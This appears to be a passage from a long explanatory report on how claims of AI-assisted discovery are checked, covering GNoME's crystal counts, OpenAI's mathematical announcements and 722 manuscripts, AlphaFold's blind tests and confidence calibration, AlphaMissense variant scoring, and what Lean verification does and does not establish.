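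Anyone claiming novelty also needs to state which sources they searched and when. The A-Lab's targets were "theoretical" only because the ICSD had no entry for them. The critics object that many known compounds, especially disordered ones, are missing from the ICSD, and that the Materials Project doesn't list disordered compounds at all.

"Discovered" claims the most of the three words. It implies three things, each of which can be false on its own: that the thing exists, that nobody knew of it before, and that the person or system named in the sentence was responsible for finding it.

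### Three announcements

According to The Stack, a technology news site, Google DeepMind announced in 2023 that GNoME had helped discover 2.2 million new crystals, which it called "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". That works out to about 2,750 crystals a year. At that rate, the 381,000 crystals that stayed on the convex hull, meaning they were predicted to be stable, would represent about 139 years, and the 736 that other researchers had independently made would represent a little over three months.

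All three figures come from the same project and differ only in the standard a crystal must meet to count as knowledge. In the same post, the company accurately described the 380,000 materials it was contributing as ones "that we predict to be stable". A careful reader could work out what the team had done, but in the 800-year comparison the company applied the word "knowledge" to crystals that the team, based on its own calculations, no longer predicted to be stable.

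In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced mathematical solutions as new when they had already been published. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, tracks on a website. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025). On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, acknowledged that the solutions were already in the literature.

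This is the A-Lab's mistake in another field. In both cases, people read a label that meant "not in this database" as "not known to anyone". Bubeck pointed out in GPT-5's defence that finding an obscure paper that the keeper of a specialist website has missed is useful. But "found" can mean either locating such a paper or solving the problem, and the post described GPT-5 as solving the problem when it had located a paper.

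The third case concerns who made the discovery. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the system was not new to its researchers, even if a search of published papers would have found nothing. "Helped to discover" is more careful than "discovered", but it doesn't specify how much of the work Claude did.

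Unpublished work increasingly complicates claims of this kind, because researchers now give drafts and data to the same models that companies later credit with discoveries. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic suggested OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work for its Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI denied it. Outsiders can't resolve such disputes without records of what the model had been given.

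An announcement can also leave out a published source. Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems, including an improved estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces of very many dimensions. Scientific American reports that the proof depended on an argument that the mathematician Miller had published with a collaborator in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller considers this effectively plagiarism. The estimate could still be new even though the argument isn't, but an announcement that doesn't separate the two gives the model credit for both.

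### Why headline counts favour the lowest rung

GNoME's counts fall as the claims get stronger, from more than a billion candidates to 736 materials that someone had made and none with a demonstrated use. A company that wants an impressive figure will naturally choose one of the larger counts, which go with the weaker claims.

Making one of GNoME's predicted crystals in a lab would not change the headline figure of 381,000, because that total already includes it. The A-Lab made 36 compounds in 17 days by its team's corrected count, or about 770 a year. If it spent a year making GNoME's crystals at that rate, chemists would learn a great deal, but the figure would stay the same.

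Checking can reduce the total. If GNoME's developers had treated hafnium and zirconium as interchangeable, or merged the lanthanides, many entries would have counted as duplicates of each other or of known compounds. Cheetham and Seshadri recommend building in this kind of chemical knowledge, which would improve a team's list but make its announcement less impressive.

Mathematicians have the same problem deciding what to count. OpenAI grouped the 722 manuscripts it published in October 2026 into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. A second proof of a theorem therefore adds a manuscript without solving another problem.

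A count of successes is also hard to interpret without a count of attempts. When OpenAI announced its ten results, it estimated that the computation for each would cost roughly $2,000 at its public prices. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news of how many other problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without success. If nine attempts failed for every one that worked, the cost per solution would be $20,000.

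### Do institutions or reporters exaggerate?

Scientists often blame journalists for inflated claims. The best-known test of this, from health research, is *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014). It compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the journal papers behind them and with 668 news stories that followed, looking for advice, causal claims or conclusions about humans that went further than the paper did.

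| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Human conclusions from animal studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

A rough calculation from these figures suggests that most exaggerated stories followed releases that were already exaggerated. If exaggerated and unexaggerated releases had received equal coverage, this would be true of about 70% of the stories with inflated advice or causal claims, and 83% of those with inflated conclusions about humans. Reporters would have introduced the exaggeration in the rest.

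The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and reporters might have independently exaggerated the same tempting subjects. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage. In a later randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues edited some releases to match the evidence and found no sign that this reduced coverage. If the same is true of AI, companies could describe their results accurately without losing much publicity.

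It may not be, because those studies covered British health research, whereas AI companies publish directly to large audiences and sell the systems they write about. Weil spread the claim about Erdős without a reporter. The studies' method would also miss some of the problem, because it treats the journal paper as the standard of accuracy. GNoME's claim of an "order-of-magnitude expansion" in known stable materials was in the *Nature* paper itself, so a press release that repeated it would have counted as accurate.

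Reporters introduced errors of their own in 2026. ETV Bharat's headline *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) misreported 372 families of results as 372 solved problems. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said that OpenAI's advisory group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them.

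Coverage can exaggerate criticism as well. The two chemists who audited GNoME wrote that the compositions were credible and the underlying approach sound, but The Stack took their audit to hint that many of the crystals "may have been effectively hallucinated".

### The case for announcing early

Developers have good reasons to publish candidates before all of them have been fully tested. No single laboratory could test everything on GNoME's list, and publishing it let other chemists pick out the entries they cared about. Publication also made the criticism possible, because Cheetham and Seshadri could count the actinium compounds in the full public file.

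OpenAI has given a different reason. It wanted to warn the mathematical community so that the field could prepare and adapt, and a doctoral student choosing a thesis problem, for example, would want that warning. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (21 September 2026), OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians.

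Both arguments are sound, but they support releasing evidence early, not describing it generously. DeepMind could have published the same file under the heading "381,000 proposed compounds" and chemists would have lost nothing. The warning is harder to defend, because OpenAI didn't say in September which problems it had solved, so the student couldn't have known whether their thesis problem was one of them.

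Competition also gives companies a reason to announce quickly. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI says it used its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems that each carry a $1 million prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. The same article describes the two companies' mathematical results as an unusual form of marketing.

### What the mathematicians recommended

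More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, protested in an open letter about how AI companies were treating their subject. OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about an external board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent body, with OpenAI's agreement, called the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It has nine unpaid members, who have no power over any company's decisions. Business Standard wrote that OpenAI formed the group, which leaves out the mathematicians' role. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, concedes that the original impetus came from OpenAI but says that members have signed nothing limiting their public statements, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements.

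AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026) opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The rest of the advice is for companies that do so anyway.

If a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants the usual preprint, peer review and talks. If nobody understands it yet, the group wants the company to do as much of the groundwork as its models allow and pay for the remaining human work. OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week later and said it had drawn on this advice. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and the news coverage show how much of the advice it followed.

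| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined, saying that such tests help it develop tools for scientists |
| Search the literature, credit earlier ideas and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and recorded changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations, and said it was exploring alternatives |
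| Name the model and publish prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost for each result | Gave average computing use and ten summaries of reasoning, but no model name, prompts or figures for each problem |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state the status of each | Released Lean versions of many proofs and promised more |
| Explain how problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Said that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems |
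| Fund human understanding through existing nonprofit institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The missing prompts matter because OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Nobody outside the company can test that claim without the prompts and the model. The claim is about the model's ability, which is a separate question from whether the proofs are right.

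The figure of 4,000 attempts partly addresses Willison's complaint. Readers still can't calculate a success rate from it, because OpenAI released only the results it judged significant, and one family may cover several problems or part of one. AGMAI had asked for the number of failures on problems of comparable difficulty, which would be much more informative.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results were formalised. It adds that formalisation can't establish novelty or importance. Someone still has to search the literature to check whether a theorem is new, as with a crystal, and OpenAI largely postponed that part of the advice.

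Critics disagree about how much credit partial compliance deserves. The Association for Human Mathematics, which campaigns for a human-centred view of the subject, gives none. AHM (2026) argues that OpenAI ignored the central premise of the group's position by testing the problems at all, and calls the release "a demonstration of power". AGMAI plainly expected that companies might refuse its first request, since it wrote others. In response to those other requests, OpenAI disclosed much more than it had in September, but little that would let an outsider reproduce a result.

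The next announcement, on 26 October, was less open. OpenAI said that its model had solved three more long-standing problems, but it released the output for only two. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical foundation of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, and that the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Checking a proof before publishing it is reasonable, but OpenAI had already announced the result, so mathematicians could not check its claim to have solved one of the most famous problems in their field.

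## How are protein structures and gene-variant predictions checked in bulk?

OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills result without publishing the proof, whereas AlphaFold's developers entered their system in a blind test run by other scientists before releasing its predictions. Biologists now rely on far more of those predictions than anyone could check one by one. AlphaMissense, which grew out of AlphaFold, is also widely used, but its scores count as only one piece of evidence in a diagnosis.

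### The blind test before release

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested how well computers can predict this shape. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Laboratories that have determined a structure but not yet published it tell the organisers, who give competitors only the sequence of amino acids. Because the structure isn't public, competitors can't adjust their programs to fit it. They typically have three weeks to submit a predicted shape, which independent assessors then compare with the experimental one.

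The main CASP score averages four percentages, which are the shares of residues predicted to within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre. If the shares are 60%, 80%, 95% and 100%, the score is about 84. Scientists regard a score above 90 as close to experimental quality. According to *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), predictions rarely scored above 90 before 2020, when AlphaFold did so for most of its targets.

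The 2020 test covered 87 protein domains, parts of proteins that fold more or less independently. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

By 2022 the AlphaFold database held 214 million structures, so 87 domains are a small sample for judging it. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that the organisers also pick targets that are harder, on average, than a randomly chosen new structure. Jumper and colleagues therefore also tested AlphaFold on 3,144 protein chains that other scientists had published after its training data ended, leaving out any that closely resembled a training example. The median error was 1.46 Å.

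### A confidence score for every residue

Users also need to know which predictions to distrust. AlphaFold gives each residue a score from 0 to 100, the pLDDT, which estimates how closely the prediction would match the experimental structure. The actual match is measured from the distances between the residue and its neighbours in the experimental structure. The measured score is the average of the shares of these distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If the four shares are 50%, 70%, 90% and 98%, the residue scores 77. During training, part of the network learns to estimate this score from proteins whose structures are known.

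A confidence score is calibrated if residues with a predicted score of 80 really do score about 80 on average. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, checked this on 10,215 chains that AlphaFold had not seen in training. The line that best fitted the results was

actual score = 0.967 × predicted score + 1.9,

so a prediction of 90 corresponds to an actual average of about 89. The correlation was 0.73, which means that the averages are right but individual residues can be far from them.

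The developers treat the backbone as generally correct where the score is above 70. Where it is above 90, about 80% of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone, also point the right way. The developers advise users not to read coordinates that score below 50 as a structure. In human proteins, 58% of residues score above 70 and 36% score above 90, while experimental structures cover only 17%.

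The score measures only local accuracy, as *Fold or flop* points out. Two domains can each have excellent scores while AlphaFold puts them in the wrong positions relative to each other, so AlphaFold estimates the accuracy of the overall arrangement separately.

CASP now also runs blind tests of confidence estimates. *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* (Fadini, Studer and Read, 2025) describes tasks in which competitors estimated the accuracy of predicted structures or picked good ones from a large pool. Yuan and colleagues found that most groups were still poor at ranking their own predictions.

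### What comparison with experiments found

Some scientists argued that when AlphaFold disagrees with a published structure, AlphaFold might be right. Crystallographers infer the positions of atoms by using X-rays to calculate a map of electron density and then fitting a model of the protein into it, and parts of the map can be unclear.

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested this argument by comparing predictions with 102 high-quality maps, which they had calculated without any information from the published models. The published models had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, and AlphaFold's predictions had an average of 0.56. The team had used AlphaFold to help produce the maps, but any resulting bias should have favoured the predictions.

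The team also measured how far each residue was from its position in the published model. For comparison, they measured how much structures of the same protein differ when scientists crystallise it in two different ways.

| Confidence score | Share of residues in the sample | Median difference | More than 2 Å away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
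| 70 to 80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, different crystal | – | 0.3 Å | 5% |

About one in ten residues predicted with very high confidence was more than 2 Å from its experimentally determined position. Some of that difference may reflect real flexibility, since 5% of residues move that far between two crystals of the same protein. Biologists comparing distantly related proteins can tolerate an error of 1 or 2 Å, but it could mislead a chemist fitting a drug molecule into a protein's binding pocket.

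Side chains were less reliable. Among residues that scored at least 70, 20% of predicted side chains differed substantially from the published model, and 7% clearly contradicted the experimental data. For two crystals of the same protein, these figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold did no better on the residues that matter most, contradicting the data for 53 (7%) of the 733 that the original papers discussed by name.

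AlphaFold's confidence scores were unusually high for this sample. Across all human proteins, *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold* reports that 39% of predicted residues score above 90, 24% between 70 and 90, and 37% below 70. If the table's error rates held for each band, nearly 40% of these residues would be misplaced by more than 2 Å, compared with 13% in the sample. This calculation treats the confidence bands as strata, as in a stratified audit. It is rough, because the sample had few low-scoring residues and many of the low-scoring residues in human proteins have no fixed position to measure an error against. But it shows why a single accuracy figure for the database would mean little without the confidence scores.

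AlphaFold does better against other kinds of experiment, several of which Kovalevskiy and colleagues at Google DeepMind review. In one, chemists linked pairs of amino acids that lay close together inside human cells, then checked whether structures also placed those pairs close together. High-confidence predictions for proteins without an experimental structure agreed with 92% of the links, and experimental structures of other proteins agreed with 89% to 99%. This evidence is valuable because it covers proteins that CASP could not have used.

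Another comparison used nuclear magnetic resonance, which measures proteins in solution. AlphaFold's model scored significantly better than the experimental one for 30% of 904 human proteins and worse for 2%. AlphaFold can therefore beat a weaker kind of experimental model, though the crystal maps show that it doesn't generally beat a good crystal structure.

Crystallographers also check predictions as part of their own work. They often need an approximate structure before they can calculate an electron density map, and AlphaFold's predictions were good enough for 208 of 215 difficult proteins. The experimental data then show where the prediction was wrong.

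### How AlphaMissense classified 71 million variants

Missense variants swap one amino acid in a protein for another, which can cause disease. In sickle-cell anaemia, for example, valine replaces a glutamic acid in haemoglobin. According to Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023), the average person carries more than 9,000 missense variants, most of them harmless. Of the more than 4 million different missense variants seen in people, experts have classified only 2% as harmful ("pathogenic") or harmless ("benign").

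AlphaMissense gave all 71 million possible missense variants a score between 0 and 1. It labelled 57% of them likely benign (about 41 million) and 32% likely pathogenic (about 23 million), and left the other 11% uncertain. The developers adapted AlphaFold and trained it on two groups of variants, treating those common in humans and closely related primates as benign and those never seen as pathogenic. These labels are crude, since many unseen variants must be harmless, but they don't require experts to classify variants.

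The developers then set the cut-offs using ClinVar, a public archive of variants and their links to disease. They labelled variants scoring below 0.34 as likely benign and those scoring above 0.564 as likely pathogenic. For the archive's known variants, 90% of these labels were correct.

As with any filter, that figure depends on the base rate, which here is the share of tested variants that are pathogenic. For example, a tool might label 90% of pathogenic variants and 10% of benign ones as pathogenic. If half of the variants it tests are pathogenic, 90% of its pathogenic labels are correct. If one in ten is pathogenic, only 50% of those labels are correct.

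### Why clinical databases can flatter a tool

*Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays* describes two ways in which testing a tool on known variants can become circular. In the simpler case, developers test the tool on some of the same variants they trained it on. In the other, the test variants are new but come from the same genes as the training variants. If nearly all the known variants in a gene are pathogenic, a tool can score well by learning to call every variant in that gene pathogenic, even if it can't tell them apart.

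AlphaMissense avoided the simpler kind of circularity because its developers didn't train it on ClinVar's classifications. But ClinVar still isn't fully independent of the training data, because clinical experts treat variants that are common in the population as more likely to be benign, and AlphaMissense learned from the same kind of frequency data.

ClinVar is also an uneven sample of human variation. *Analysis of AlphaMissense data in different protein groups and structural context* warns that it may over-represent intensively studied genes. It may also contain too few of the most damaging variants, because they might be lethal before birth.

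Developers also have some freedom in choosing how to compare a new tool with earlier ones. In *Interpreting protein variant effects with computational predictors and deep mutational scanning*, Livesey and Marsh (2022) observe that developers usually find their own new tool better than all the earlier ones.

### Testing thousands of variants in the laboratory

Deep mutational scanning tests gene variants without relying on clinical records. Researchers make thousands of versions of one gene, each with a different amino acid change, and put them into cells that need the protein to grow or produce a signal. They sequence the genes before and after selecting cells for growth or signal. The versions that became rarer damaged the protein.

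*Using deep mutational scanning to benchmark variant effect predictors* (Livesey and Marsh, 2020) compared 46 computer tools with 31 deep mutational scanning experiments. The experiments tended to separate pathogenic from benign variants better than even the best tools. *Updated benchmarking of variant effect predictors using deep mutational scanning* (Livesey and Marsh, 2023) extended the comparison to 55 tools and 26 human proteins. Some experiments identified disease variants exceptionally well, while others did so poorly. An experiment measures one function of a protein in one kind of cell, which may not be the function that matters in a patient.

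Those comparisons came before AlphaMissense. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaMissense predicted laboratory measurements more accurately than any other tool the company tested. Smaller studies by outside researchers show that the results can vary a lot from gene to gene.

*Genetic variant classification by predicted protein structure* tested 37 variants of the gene IRF6 in zebrafish that lacked a working copy, and counted a variant as benign if it restored normal development. AlphaMissense correctly classified all 19 harmful variants, but it also classified 15 of the 18 benign ones as pathogenic. *Assessing the Utility of ColabFold and AlphaMissense in Determining Missense Variant Pathogenicity* examined 61 variants in genes for a receptor that carries signals from nerves to muscles. AlphaMissense classified 39 correctly and 14 incorrectly, and rated 8 as uncertain. Most of its errors were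 again false alarms. An older tool, AlamutVP, classified only 17 correctly, but it made just one error because it left the other 43 unclassified.

These studies cover a few genes that the researchers chose for their own reasons, so they can't establish an overall error rate. A larger comparison, *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification*, used 5,845 variants that had been through an evidence-based classification. AlphaMissense agreed on 86% of the 1,576 pathogenic variants and 72% of the 184 benign ones. The other 4,085 had too little evidence to be classified either way, but AlphaMissense classified about 90% of them. Doctors would most like help with these variants, but nobody yet knows how often the tool is right about them.

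### How a score changes a diagnosis

Clinical geneticists in many countries follow guidelines from two American professional bodies for combining different kinds of evidence about a variant. A computed score originally counted only as "supporting" evidence, the weakest level, and only when several tools agreed. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) replaced this with a rule based on the tools' measured performance. Some tools can now provide "strong" evidence or better if their scores are extreme enough.

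The rule uses a likelihood ratio, which says how many times more common a score is among pathogenic variants than among benign ones. Multiplying the odds that a variant is pathogenic by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

*ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* measured likelihood ratios for AlphaMissense scores in BRCA1, a gene in which harmful variants greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Scores of 0.75 or more had a ratio of 2^2.81, or about 7. If a patient's BRCA1 variant has a 10% probability of being pathogenic before the score is considered, the odds are 1 to 9, or 0.11. A score of 0.80 multiplies those odds by 7 to give 0.78, which is a probability of 0.78/1.78 ≈ 44%.

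The score makes the variant much more likely to be pathogenic than it was before, but it is still more likely to be benign. AlphaMissense's catalogue nevertheless labels a variant with a score of 0.80 "likely pathogenic". Clinical geneticists use that label only when they are at least 90% certain that a variant is pathogenic. As with "stable" crystals, a reader who doesn't know which definition applies can badly misjudge the evidence.

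A low score can be more decisive. In BRCA1, a score of 0.34 or below had a likelihood ratio of about 1/24, which would reduce a 10% probability to less than 0.5%.

In practice, laboratories add points instead of multiplying odds. Supporting evidence is worth one point, moderate evidence two and strong evidence four, with negative points for evidence that a variant is benign. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*, which calibrated AlphaMissense in this way, assumes a starting probability of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 350 for the highest level of evidence, which is worth eight points. Each point therefore multiplies the odds by the eighth root of 350, or about 2.1, so moderate evidence needs a likelihood ratio of at least 4.3 and strong evidence at least 18.7.

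The patient's score, with a ratio of 7, counts for two points. Strong evidence of harm from a reliable laboratory test would bring the total to six. Six points multiply the odds by about 81, from 1/9 to 9, which is a probability of 90%. This calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, and it would overstate the certainty if both reflected the same fact about the protein.

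Some geneticists worried that the new rule would count the evidence as strong for too many variants. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* checked the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases. The median person had one rare variant with strong computed evidence of harm, and nobody had more than four, which is few enough for a specialist to examine each one.

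Using the same cut-offs for every gene may still be too crude. In BRCA1, the researchers got good results with cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.75, well above those in the catalogue. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* proposes setting cut-offs separately for each gene where the data allow.

### Why predicted crystals are harder to check this way

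GNoME's crystals came from the same company, but nobody could check them in quite the same way.

| | AlphaFold | AlphaMissense | GNoME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental answers for testing | Unpublished structures in CASP, and structures newer than the training data | Clinical classifications and laboratory measurements | 736 crystals that others had made independently |
| Score for each item | Expected accuracy of each residue | Estimated likelihood that the variant is pathogenic | Calculated energy, which isn't the chance that someone can make the crystal |
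| Developer's wording | "Predicted" structures | "Likely" pathogenic or benign, and not for direct clinical use | "Predicted to be stable", but also "discovered" |

The smallest difference between AlphaFold and GNoME is in the wording, since Google DeepMind also called the GNoME crystals predictions in places. A more important difference is that AlphaFold starts from the sequence of a protein that, in most cases, some organism makes. That protein exists even if the predicted shape is wrong. A predicted crystal may not exist at all, and a failed attempt to make it doesn't prove that it can't exist.

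Materials scientists could copy some of these safeguards. Laboratories could hold back newly solved crystal structures for a blind test, and developers could use a network like the one Jakob and colleagues trained to attach a probability of disorder to every entry. Both steps would help address chemists' main objection to GNoME's list, which concerned disorder, though neither would show which crystals chemists can make.

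### Where the safeguards fail

Many proteins have disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. By one estimate, these regions contain 37% to 50% of the residues in human proteins. AlphaFold still outputs coordinates for them, so a user who ignores the confidence score will see a structure where there is none. The score is usually low in these regions. *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold* found that 78% of residues in regions that other software predicted to be disordered scored below 50. Some of the regions with higher scores may take on a fixed shape only when they bind to another molecule, and AlphaFold's standard predictions don't include that molecule.

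Unfamiliar proteins are a smaller problem than they used to be. In the 2024 round of CASP, at least one competitor got the overall fold right for every target. But confidence in the predictions still drops when a protein is less similar to those with known structures. Where a nearly identical structure was available, 72% of human residues had confidence scores above 90, compared with 52% where the closest match shared only 20% to 50% of its sequence. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, reports that the newer AlphaFold 3 server beat AlphaFold 2 on easier targets but not on harder ones.

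Structure predictions can also be wrong when a protein is altered. One CASP target was a shortened piece of a viral protein. The cut had apparently made one end fold back on itself, but most competitors predicted the shape that end would have had in the full-length protein. Yuan and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2 is insensitive to such cuts and to mutations. A predicted structure is therefore poor evidence of what a missense variant does. AlphaMissense doesn't try to predict how a variant changes the structure.

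Held-out tests include only proteins whose structures someone has determined, so proteins that are hard to purify or crystallise rarely appear in them. AlphaFold's calibration is therefore least certain for the proteins where scientists have the fewest alternatives to it. AlphaMissense has the same problem with under-studied genes. If experts have classified only a handful of a gene's variants, nobody can set a reliable cut-off for that gene or notice that the general one is wrong, as it seems to be for IRF6.

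AlphaMissense may also be less accurate for under-studied populations, because it was trained to treat unseen variants as pathogenic. A harmless variant that is common in a rarely sequenced population could be missing from the training data's list of common variants, and the model might then score it and similar variants too high. Clinical archives would probably hold few records from that population to reveal the mistake. Measuring how often this happens would require accuracy figures broken down by ancestry.

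## What happened when an AI system released 722 mathematical manuscripts?

A computer can check every step of a formalised proof, which is more thorough than any test of a crystal or a gene variant. But people still had most of the checking to do after OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026. More than half of the main results came without a formalised proof, and even a formalised proof can address the wrong question or repeat a known result.

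The release followed a quarrel over an earlier OpenAI announcement. On 8 September, the company said that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem. According to company figures in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement complaining that the company had rushed the announcement, leaving no time for a proper write-up or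 for citing earlier work.

The manuscripts came out four weeks later. They contained 372 families of results, which came from about 4,000 attempted problems. OpenAI withheld the prompts, the model's name and the problems the model failed to solve. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times.

The major claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate answers to certain hard problems, and a solution to the free group factor problem, which specialists in operator algebras had failed to settle since the 1940s.

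Another result is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. This follows from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November, since the hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has real part exactly 1/2. The theorem is therefore true, but the argument in OpenAI's manuscript could still be wrong, and anyone who wants to reuse its method has to check it separately.

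### The first corrections

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after posting them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. The company also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs, correcting some statements, clarifying hypotheses and updating a citation. At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals.

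Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. If the first account is right, OpenAI was still auditing the manuscripts after announcing them.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the error rate is unknown because nobody has read most of the others closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the proofs that nobody has formalised.

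Only about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. The two figures may differ because "full verification" can include checks other than a Lean proof.

Formalised proofs may also be rarer in some fields than in others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his specialty, number theory. Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a formal verification. Finding the right manuscripts also took work, since OpenAI's guide to the collection ran to about 40 pages. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even going through the abstracts overwhelming.

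Buzzard chose manuscripts in his own field, so his reading can't show how common errors are in the whole release, though a random sample could. If specialists checked 60 randomly chosen unformalised manuscripts and found no serious errors, the 95% upper bound on the share with serious errors would be about 5%.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, given how sceptical mathematicians are of AI. That would have cut the first batch by more than half, but the company would have lost little, because it could have added the rest as it formalised them. Townsend wasn't surprised that one error had spread to several manuscripts. When a model builds one result on another, an error in one can invalidate every result that depends on it.

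### What a Lean check leaves open

Lean rejects a proof if a sign error breaks the argument. This guarantee is much stronger than a referee's, and it doesn't weaken as proofs get longer.

However, it covers only the theorem in the code, and formal definitions have conventions that readers may not expect. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing a number by zero also gives 0. If the person or model writing a formal statement overlooks such a convention, the statement may be provable for a reason unrelated to the original problem.

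OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof shows how much can depend on whether the formal statement matches the problem. The company withheld the proof in October while five outside physicists assessed it, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They published the code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand".

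This is how formal verification is supposed to save work. The physicists could concentrate on what the code was meant to prove instead of following a million lines of reasoning. But this approach depended on the theorem being the right one.

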